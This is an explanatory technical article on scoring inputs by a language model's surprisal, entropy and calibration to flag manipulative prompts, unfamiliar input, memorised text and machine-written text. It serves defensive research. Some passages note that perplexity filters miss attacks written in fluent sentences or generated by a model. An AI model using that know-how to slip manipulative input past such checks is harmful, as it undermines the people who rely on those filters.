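# What a language model's uncertainty about its input reveals about manipulation and distribution shift

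## What does a language model's uncertainty about its input consist of?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, based on the text so far. A chat assistant writes by making such a prediction, picking a continuation, and repeating. The model also computes a probability for each piece of text it did not write, such as text from a user, a web page or another program. Anyone who can see those probabilities can measure how well the model predicted the text.

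Researchers use this measurement to look for inputs built to manipulate the model and for inputs unlike its training data, on which it may be less reliable. They also use it to judge whether a particular text was in the training data, or whether a machine wrote it. All four applications use the same few quantities, most of which come from the information theory that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948.

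### The next-token distribution

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word and that come from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the conversion as

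$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. At $T=1$ the model samples from its probabilities as they stand. A lower temperature moves probability towards the tokens that already had the most.

These probabilities, and therefore how unexpected a word is, depend heavily on the preceding text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) illustrates this with invented figures for a sentence that begins "The sun". The model gives "is" a probability of 0.40, "was" 0.25 and "also" 0.20. If "also" comes next, the probability that "rises" follows is 0.88, because *The Sun Also Rises* is the title of a Hemingway novel. If "is" comes next, it is 0.001. The probability of the whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities, one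 per token.

Scoring a prompt takes little extra computation. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current models, must already process every position of the prompt, in a single pass, before it can answer. The first token of the reply comes from the distribution at the last position, so the reply needs only that one. To score the prompt, one also computes the distributions at the earlier positions, which takes a modest amount of arithmetic and memory at the output layer, and looks up the probability each gave to the token that came next. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) uses this method to measure how much probability a model assigns to each point on a rating scale, without generating an answer.

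### Surprisal, entropy and rank

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 0.25 has 2 bits, one with probability 0.01 has 6.64 bits, and one that was certain has 0. Katz explicitly uses the word only in its information-theoretic sense, not to describe a state of mind, and that is the sense that matters for all the uses above.

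*What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) explains that surprisal can also be read as the number of bits needed to encode the text under a compression scheme built from the model. The same paper notes that a high value can mean either that the text carries a lot of information or that the model was bad at predicting it. We can't tell which from surprisal alone, and this ambiguity affects everything built on it.

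Entropy is the surprisal to expect at a position before the next token is known. *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024) defines it in just this way, as the expected value of surprisal over the vocabulary $V$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) \log p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If only three tokens are possible at a position, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits, whichever token appears.

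Excess surprisal is surprisal minus entropy, $s_t - H_t$. In the three-token case, the likeliest token has an excess of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 bits, and either of the other two has an excess of +0.5. The subtraction matters because entropy varies widely between positions. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured a median entropy of 0.02 nats when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, processed its own chat replies, and 1.74 nats on web text. A token with a surprisal of 2 nats is therefore only slightly more surprising than expected at the typical web position (an excess of 0.26), but much more so at the typical chat position (1.98). The paper also uses a relative version, $(s_t - H_t)/H_t$, which is about 0.15 for the web position and 99 for the chat position. A weakness of this ratio is that small absolute differences make it very large when entropy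 is close to zero.

Token rank depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. The most likely token at a position has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. A few very large ranks can dominate an average, so researchers commonly average the logarithm of the rank instead, as *DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) does for one of its scores.

A sample output in FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs* shows both measures, log-probability and rank, for the tokens of a prompt. The token "system", near the start, has a log-probability of −11.96 nats and a rank of 8,063. That is a probability of about 6 in a million, or 17 bits of surprisal. Yet the token appears to be just the label that opens a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model), so a single improbable token is poor evidence of manipulation or distribution shift. The line break after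 it has rank 1 but a probability of only about 14%, so even the model's first choice can carry nearly 3 bits of surprisal.

### Scores for a whole text

The usual summary of a text is its mean surprisal per token, also called log-perplexity:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s_t$$

Perplexity is the exponential of this mean, $e^{\bar{s}}$ if the surprisals are in nats or $2^{\bar{s}}$ if they are in bits. Suppose a text has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 6.64 bits, the mean is 3.21 bits, and the perplexity is about 9.3. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about nine equally likely tokens. The third token contributes more than two thirds of the total surprisal, and a single rare name can do the same in a short text.

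In a long text the problem is the reverse. Imagine 300 tokens of which 280 average 2 bits and 20 consecutive ones, pasted in by someone else, average 12 bits. The mean over the whole text is 2.67 bits and the perplexity about 6.3, against 4 without the insertion, a difference that a change of topic could easily produce. Windowed perplexity deals with this by computing perplexity over every stretch of $w$ tokens and keeping the highest value:

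$$\text{PPL}_w = \max_j \exp\left(\frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=j}^{j+w-1} s_t\right)$$

with surprisals in nats. With a window of 20 tokens, the score of the same text is 4,096. The price is that a maximum over many windows tends to grow with the length of the text, simply because a long text offers more chances for an odd stretch, so a cut-off that suits short prompts will flag too many long ones.

Cross-entropy brings in a second source. Let $B$ be whatever produced the text and $A$ the model that scores it. At one position the cross-entropy is the average surprisal under $A$ of tokens that come from $B$:

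$$H(p^B, p^A) = -\sum_{v \in V} p^B(v) \log p^A(v)$$

Radvand and colleagues average this cross-entropy over the positions of the text. It equals $B$'s entropy if $A$ and $B$ are the same model and exceeds it if they differ. The gap measures how badly $A$'s probabilities fit $B$'s output. For example, suppose $A$ gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, as before, and $B$ gives them 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. $B$'s entropy is 1.5 bits, but the average surprisal of its tokens under $A$ is 1.75 bits. $B$ can also be a person. Nobody can write down a person's next-token probabilities, but the mean surprisal of the person's text under $A$ is an estimate of the cross-entropy, and it gets better as the text gets longer.

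### Why a model's own text has zero excess surprisal

Suppose a model writes a text by sampling from its own distribution at temperature 1. At each position, token $v$ turns up with probability $p(v)$ and then has surprisal $-\log p(v)$. The average excess is therefore

$$\sum_{v} p(v)\,\bigl(-\log p(v) - H\bigr) = H - H = 0$$

In the three-token case, the excess is −0.5 half of the time and +0.5 the other half, so its expected value is zero. The same is true at every position, whatever came before, and therefore for the text as a whole. This holds even for a terrible model of language, because it requires only that the text be sampled from the model.

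In any particular text, mean surprisal will differ from mean entropy by some amount. Radvand and colleagues prove that the chance of a gap of a given size shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. Tokens depend on one another, which complicates the proof, so Radvand and colleagues write the gap as an average of terms that each have an expected value of zero given everything before them. This is enough for standard bounds to apply.

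The identity holds only when tokens are sampled and scored with the same probabilities and the same context. If the model in the example samples at temperature 0.5, its probabilities sharpen to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the sampled tokens have a mean surprisal of 1.33 bits under the original distribution, an excess of −0.17 bits. If it always picks the most likely token, the excess is −0.5 bits. Scoring a reply without the prompt that led to it also changes the distributions, so the identity no longer holds.

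Zero excess surprisal also doesn't show that a source has the same distribution as $A$. Suppose $B$ chooses between the first two tokens with probability 0.5 each and never produces the third. Its mean surprisal under $A$ is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 bits, which equals $A$'s entropy, so the excess is zero even though $B$ differs from $A$. The guarantees of Radvand and colleagues therefore cover only sources that differ from the model by some minimum amount, on a measure that their test can detect.

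A positive excess means that less likely tokens came up more often than the model's distribution implied. Another author may have written the text, the subject may be unfamiliar, or someone may have tampered with it. The model may also be poorly calibrated. If it is overconfident, with probabilities more concentrated than the real frequencies justify, even ordinary human text will show an excess. A negative excess means that tokens came from the top of the distribution more often than sampling would produce. Low-temperature generation does this, as we saw in the numbers above, and so does formulaic or repetitive writing if the model's probabilities are too spread out for that text.

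### Who can see the probabilities

Whoever runs the model can see all of this. The *sampling_params* documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, describes an option that returns log-probabilities at each position in the prompt, for up to the whole vocabulary. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* describes a similar option, off by default, and lists scoring prompts among its uses. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters, anyone with the hardware can run it and get these values.

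Scoring a prompt is much harder for customers of closed models. Companies that return log-probabilities at all often do so only for tokens that the model generates, not for those in the prompt. Because of this limit, *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) used a weaker test, which asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a yes-or-no question and compared the probabilities of the two answers. OpenAI once offered an "echo" setting that returned the probabilities of supplied text, but *BBox-Adapter* (2024) listed it as deprecated.

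Access to the log-probabilities of generated tokens has narrowed too. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that OpenAI returned the 20 most likely candidate tokens for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, none for GPT-5, and at most 5 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, depending on configuration. Google stopped offering log-probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. A survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) found documented limits of 20 candidates at several other providers and 5 for Alibaba's Qwen models. Chauvin and colleagues got log-probabilities from 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models.

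A list of the top 20 tokens also omits part of the distribution. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) groups all the remaining tokens into a single "other" category and accepts that this makes the entropy estimate slightly too low. The size of the error depends on how much probability lies outside the list and how it is spread. If 5% is spread evenly over a thousand tokens, the estimate is half a bit too low. The list would also leave out a supplied token at rank 8,063, like "system" above, even though the most surprising tokens are the ones of interest.

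A model's log-probabilities can also vary when the input stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the log-probabilities it returned fluctuated because other users' requests in the same batch and differences in hardware affect the arithmetic. Very small differences between two scores may reflect only this variation.

Outsiders who can't see a model's token probabilities have two substitutes, neither very good. The first is to estimate the distribution by sampling the model repeatedly at each position. Radvand and colleagues found that 1,000 samples per position came close to the exact probabilities in most of their settings. A 300-token text would then need 300,000 samples, and a token with a probability of one in 100,000 would still be missing from its position's sample 99% of the time. The second is to score the text with an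 open-weight model. This takes little compute, but it measures that model's surprisal, which is only indirect evidence of the target's. In practice, the provider of a closed model can run these checks on incoming prompts, but outsiders mostly cannot.

### Four things a score might reveal

Manipulation should raise surprisal when an attacker searches for the string with the strongest effect on a model's behaviour. Nothing in that search favours text that a person would write, and gibberish has high surprisal. The argument does not apply to an attacker who writes ordinary sentences, because those sentences are not improbable.

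Unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input should also raise surprisal, since the model had little chance to learn which tokens follow which. Even in theory, though, a text can be abnormal by being too predictable, because nearly all samples from a source belong to its typical set, where mean surprisal is close to the source's entropy.

A text from the training data should have lower surprisal, because training raises the probability of exactly those tokens. The drop is easier to see in raw surprisal than in excess surprisal, which is surprisal minus entropy, because memorisation lowers entropy too. Suppose the model has memorised a passage and gives each actual token a probability of 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 on one alternative. The surprisal is about 0.01 bits and the entropy is about 0.08 bits, so the excess is only about −0.07 bits.

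Machine-written text should also score low if the scoring model resembles the one that wrote it, because its tokens come from the high-probability part of a similar distribution. People choose words for reasons that the distribution only partly captures.

Two of these causes therefore raise the score and two lower it. Opposing causes can occur together and cancel out, as when an attacker has a model write the attack. Innocent text also affects the score: typos, rare names and minority languages raise it, while licence terms and famous quotations lower it. Even when a score is highly unusual, it may be impossible to tell from the score alone which of these is responsible.

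### Measuring a detector

A detector based on a score needs a cut-off, and its results depend on where the cut-off lies. The most common way to report performance without choosing one is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random positive case, such as an attack, scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three attacks score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless prompts score 5, 3 and 2. The attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a score that ranks every attack above every harmless prompt gives 1.

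An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the score separates the two classes, but in the opposite direction from the one assumed. Su and colleagues assumed that machine-written text has higher entropy than human text and tested this on text from seven models. The average AUROC was 0.57 on news articles and 0.59 on Wikipedia paragraphs, but 0.39 on short stories. A detector that relied on entropy would need information about the genre to determine whether high entropy points to machine or human writing.

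AUROC can overstate or understate how useful a detector is, because it gives equal weight to cut-offs that nobody would use. If a tenth of harmless prompts score above every attack and the rest score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.90. But an operator who can tolerate flagging only 1% of harmless prompts has to set the cut-off inside that top tenth, and so catches no attacks. If instead half of the attacks score above every harmless prompt and the other half have the same distribution of scores as harmless prompts, the AUROC is only 0.75, but the same operator catches about half of the attacks.

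For this reason, the more informative figure is often the share of real cases that a detector catches at a fixed false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Even a low rate can be too high when real cases are rare. If 10 prompts in 10,000 are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of them at a 1% false-positive rate raises about 109 alarms, and about 100 of those are false. The rate also depends on the kind of innocent text. An operator who sets the cut-off to give a 1% rate on English news doesn't know what rate it will give on source code or another language.

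## Are the model's probabilities calibrated, and what does post-training change?

A surprisal of 10 bits means that the model gave a token a probability of about one in a thousand. Such tokens may actually occur more or less often than that. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that tokens given a probability of 0.7 come next about 70% of the time.

The strict definition covers the whole distribution. Take all the positions where the model predicts the same distribution $q$ over the vocabulary. The model is fully calibrated if the tokens that actually follow have the frequencies in $q$:

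$$\Pr(Y = v \mid q) = q(v) \quad \text{for every token } v$$

The mean surprisal at those positions is then $-\sum_v q(v)\log q(v)$, which is the entropy of $q$. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use this argument to show that a fully calibrated model's mean surprisal equals its mean entropy. Excess surprisal therefore averages zero on human text if the model is calibrated on that kind of text, and it averages zero on the model's own samples whether or not the model is calibrated.

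### Measuring calibration

Most tests check something weaker. They take the probability of the model's top choice as its confidence, sort the predictions into bins by confidence, and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

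Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions in three bins:

| Mean confidence | Predictions | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 200 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.60 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but the ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. The ECE also depends on the number and width of the bins, so ECEs from different papers are only roughly comparable.

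For multiple-choice questions, the same calculation works on the probabilities of the answer letters. Open-ended answers need an extra step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence.

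A calibrated model can still be useless. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it ignored the context and always predicted each token at its overall frequency in the language. An ECE computed on top choices also doesn't measure how the model spreads the remaining probability, and the most surprising tokens come from that remainder.

### Base models on familiar text

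There is reason to expect a base model, which has had only next-token pretraining, to be well calibrated. Suppose it is 70% confident on some class of questions but right on 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the mean surprisal of the correct answers by about 0.02 nats. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training to minimise surprisal should find such easy improvements. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would help. They assume that pretraining finds these adjustments, which is plausible only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, roughly how its answers will be distributed.

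In more than 650 evaluations, Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The same models were poorly calibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step before answering, a setting in which the final answer is hard to predict at the start.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated when the answer options were shown with letters. But calibration could depend on a detail of the format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

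The most relevant figures for scoring text come from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who measured next-token calibration on English web prose collected in August 2026. Across 23 base models from the Pythia and Qwen families, the expected calibration error was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. They also fitted corrections to the full distributions of 45 models, and no correction reduced mean surprisal on held-out text by more than 0.34%. A more flexible correction might have reduced it further, so this doesn't rule out larger errors. Still, these results are good evidence that a base model's raw probabilities are close to right on ordinary English web pages.

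### Right on average, wrong on one kind of input

Calibration is measured over a collection of inputs, and errors within the collection can cancel. Suppose a model makes 900 predictions on English text and 100 on Welsh, all with a confidence of 0.8. It is right on 85% of the English predictions and 35% of the Welsh ones. That makes 765 + 35 = 800 correct predictions out of 1,000, so the ECE is zero overall but 45 percentage points on Welsh alone.

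Pretraining does little to prevent this when a group is small, because the group contributes little to the average loss that training minimises, and inputs absent from the training data contribute nothing. Multicalibration is a stricter criterion that requires calibration within every group on a fixed list. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common measure of multicalibration that weights each group's error by the group's size, so a large error on a rare kind of input can still look small. Someone also has to put the group on the list, which is difficult for an attack that nobody has seen yet.

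Researchers were studying uncertainty estimates under dataset shift before chat assistants existed. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) built a large benchmark of classifiers under dataset shift, where reliable uncertainty estimates matter most, because they knew of no rigorous comparison at that scale.

Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, using only trivia questions. On new trivia questions, the larger models' predictions were very well calibrated. On other tasks they were often poorly calibrated, mostly because they were underconfident, but they sometimes still ranked questions well. On arithmetic, for example, they separated questions the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.93. A detector that needs only a ranking can therefore work on shifted inputs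 even when its probabilities are wrong, but a cut-off chosen on the old inputs will be in the wrong place.

A model's own writing can also be a shifted input. Braverman and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that the entropy of OpenAI's GPT-2 drifted upwards as it generated more text, whereas a perfectly calibrated generator's would have stayed level. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the test on 19 base models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Mean surprisal on the human originals stayed flat or fell slightly along the text, while entropy on the generated versions kept rising, probably because each slightly odd token becomes part of the context for the next, moving the model further from its training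 text. Larger models did little better on stories and Wikipedia. At the rate Cao and colleagues estimate for such text, reducing the calibration error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data.

This is compatible with the good next-token results, which are for human-written contexts. But it means that the raw surprisal of a long sampled text depends on its length.

### Many good continuations, or ignorance

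A language model can be uncertain about the next word because the language allows many continuations (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks information (epistemic uncertainty). *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. After "Vänern is", many continuations are acceptable, and no amount of training would remove the uncertainty. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", essentially one continuation is right, so a model that spreads its probability over several countries lacks a fact.

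Entropy mixes the two because it depends only on the predicted probabilities. If a model gives two words 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit, whether a writer could equally well use either word or only one is correct. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues write the mixture for a calibrated model as

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(q)]}_{\text{mean entropy}} = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y; X \mid q)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

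where $X$ is the context and $Y$ the next token. The last term is the information about the next token that the context contains and the prediction fails to use. The model's output gives only the sum.

If a model stays calibrated on an unfamiliar subject, it spreads its probability more widely, so entropy rises with surprisal and excess surprisal stays near zero. Excess surprisal therefore responds only to unfamiliarity that the model's probabilities don't account for. Raw surprisal responds to unfamiliarity in either case, but it also responds to harmless variety. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports results consistent with this. Across tokens, estimated ignorance correlated more strongly with surprisal than with entropy, and estimated variety correlated more strongly with entropy.

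To separate uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to variety in the text, Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They labeled LLaMA 7B's uncertainty as ignorance where LLaMA 30B was nearly certain, and as variety where LLaMA 30B was also uncertain. Among tokens with similar entropy under the small model, a cut-off on that entropy was barely better than guessing at predicting the label, with an AUROC of 0.54. A linear classifier on the small model's internal activations reached 0.94, and 0.82 on code after training only on Wikipedia. The activations therefore contain information about the source of the uncertainty that entropy lacks. These figures exclude borderline tokens. In a similar test with a 65-billion-parameter model as the stand-in, including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 75%. The method also mislabels ignorance as variety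 when neither model knows the answer.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model at test time. They placed a candidate continuation in the context and checked how readily the model copied it, expecting it to copy more when it lacked the answer. The AUROC reached 0.71 on LLaMA models, but on Pythia models the method did no better than entropy alone.

Another approach is to train several models that differ only in their random starting point and measure how much they disagree. Disagreement indicates ignorance, but this method misses the many errors the models share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that disagreement among three models accounted for about 9% of the epistemic part at 447 million parameters and 14% at 9.7 billion. These percentages depend on an assumed value for the true entropy of the text, which nobody knows.

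Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that current uncertainty estimators work well on unambiguous questions but perform close to chance on ambiguous ones. Most positions in ordinary text are ambiguous in this sense, so success on questions with a single answer is weak evidence that an estimator will work on ordinary prose.

### What post-training does to the distribution

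Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, adds other objectives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards replies that people are likely to prefer, which makes those replies more probable regardless of how often people would write them. If 60% of writers would choose one wording and 40% another, and the first earns slightly more reward, training can push its probability far above 0.6.

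OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) is the usual reference for the damage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that post-training worsens calibration even when accuracy improves. More recent measurements agree. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They ran each post-trained model with and without its chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into turns. The ECE, in percentage points, was:

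| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Mean of all six models | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. Most of the harm came from the training itself and a smaller part from the template.

It is less clear which stage of post-training is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that calibration remained fairly good after supervised fine-tuning on example replies, but was badly damaged by later training on preferences between replies. That fits their theory, since supervised fine-tuning still minimises surprisal. But *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that errors in sampling from a target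 distribution grew at every stage of post-training in the OLMo-2 family. A Mistral model whose publisher describes only supervised fine-tuning was also worse than its base version. The two studies measure different things, so supervised fine-tuning may keep confidence in answers fairly well calibrated while distorting the spread of probabilities that text scoring relies on.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. To that approximation, RLHF had raised the calibrated probabilities to the power of 2.5 and rescaled them to add up to 1. If the true probabilities of three tokens are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, a model sharpened this way gives them about 0.74, 0.13 and 0.13. Its entropy falls from 1.5 bits to 1.09, while the mean surprisal of ordinary text rises from 1.5 bits to 1.69,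 so surprisal now exceeds entropy by an average of 0.60 bits per token even when nothing is wrong with the text. The increase in surprisal is largest for rare tokens, and one that had 10 bits at the same position would have about 23.

Real post-training is less uniform than this. Cao and colleagues found the same two changes, lower entropy on generated text and higher surprisal on human text, but the size of the effect varied between models. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

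Outsiders can mostly test only the probabilities that the leading closed models state in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found GPT-4's stated confidence better calibrated than its token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who asked about each answer option separately, got a worse result with open models. The percentages stated by the Llama 3.1 70B assistant had an ECE of 41 points. Dai and colleagues compared 16 newer models on simulated cases whose true probabilities they could calculate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities on one of the three tasks, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 did on the other two. However, a model's good forecast of whether a company will default is not evidence that it assigns accurate probabilities to the tokens of a prompt.

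### Scoring text with an assistant model

The base model is normally the better choice for scoring text. Post-training usually optimises only the assistant's replies, so it doesn't keep the probabilities of user text accurate. A zero point for excess surprisal that is correct for the base model will make ordinary human writing look suspicious when used with the assistant. Text that resembles the assistant's own replies can look less suspicious than it should, a problem that also affects detectors of machine-written text.

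When only the assistant version of a model is available, or when the question is how the assistant responds to the input, the baseline has to come from harmless text of the same kind, scored by the same version of the model. Fitting a temperature on that text can remove part of the sharpening. Changing only the temperature doesn't affect token ranks, but the rest of post-training can change them.

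Comparing two scores from an assistant model also requires keeping the surrounding template, the instructions and the position of the text in the conversation the same. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the user's turn to the assistant's, the model's probability that the answer was correct rose by 16 percentage points on average. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base version to paraphrases of the same question.

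## Why does low probability not reliably mark unfamiliar input?

A model can assign higher probability to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, as experiments on image models showed in 2018. Researchers had proposed using low probability to detect out-of-distribution inputs as early as the 1990s, because a model learns to give high probability to data like its training data. Much of the reason unfamiliar inputs can score higher is arithmetic that also applies to text.

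### House numbers that outscored the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Glow, a model that computes an exact likelihood (strictly, a probability density) for an image. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored new images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They reported scores in bits per dimension, which is the average surprisal over the values that make up an image, much as mean surprisal is the average over tokens.

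The new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per value and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average house-number image had a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than the average CIFAR-10 image, even though the model had trained on CIFAR-10. A detector that flags low likelihood would therefore flag the CIFAR-10 images instead of the house numbers.

The same thing happened with two other types of image model and with other pairs of datasets. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave 2.96 bits to new clothing and 1.83 to handwritten digits, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed the result, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the gap was there throughout. The effect ran in only one direction, however, and a model trained on house numbers did not assign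 higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits.

Researchers still haven't resolved the problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) begins with the same pair of datasets, on which likelihood gives an AUROC below 0.10.

### Surprisal is entropy plus mismatch

Let $p$ be the model and $q$ the source of the input. The average log-probability that the model gives to data from $q$ splits into two parts:

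$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the source. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is cross-entropy minus entropy. It is never negative, and it measures the mismatch between source and model. With the signs reversed, mean surprisal is the sum of these two terms, and only the KL divergence is related to unfamiliarity.

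If a model has perfectly learned a training source with an entropy of 3 bits per token, new text from that source averages 3 bits of surprisal per token. Text from a foreign source with an entropy of 1 bit and a 1.5-bit mismatch with the model averages only 2.5 bits, so judged by probability, it looks more familiar than the training data. Better training can't fix this, since the model has already learned its training source perfectly.

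*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses this decomposition to explain the image results. House numbers are visually simpler than animals and vehicles and presumably have much lower entropy. This also explains why the effect runs in only one direction. If the training source has an entropy of 1 bit and the foreign source 3 bits, the foreign text averages at least 3 bits whatever the mismatch, so a perfect model correctly gives it lower probability on average than the training text.

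Individual likelihoods could still overlap a lot despite a difference in averages, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound. Suppose one familiar and one foreign input are drawn at random, and the difference in their log-likelihoods has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\mu$ favours the foreign source, the foreign input has the higher likelihood with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. When the mean gap is five times the standard deviation, picking the less likely input as the foreign one would be wrong for at least 96% of pairs.

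Nalisnick and colleagues had given a more geometric account of their own result. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they sit in the middle of the region where the model puts its density. For a variant of Glow that is easier to analyse, they approximated the difference in mean log-likelihood by a formula whose one-dimensional form, when both sources have the same mean, is

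$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{d^2 \log p}{dx^2}\,\bigl(\sigma_q^2 - \sigma_p^2\bigr)$$

Near a peak of the density the second derivative is negative, so data from an unfamiliar source gets a higher likelihood than the training data if its variance is lower ($\sigma_q^2 < \sigma_p^2$). Fading images towards grey, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood, as predicted. This fits the entropy explanation, because less varied data generally has lower entropy.

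Entropy is probably only part of the explanation for images. Images of house numbers and CIFAR-10's images of things like frogs don't overlap as categories, so a perfect model of CIFAR-10 should give house numbers a density of zero, and the mismatch should be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that nobody observes this, so poor model fit may be part of the problem. A language model differs because softmax gives every token some probability, so the mismatch over a text of limited length is finite.

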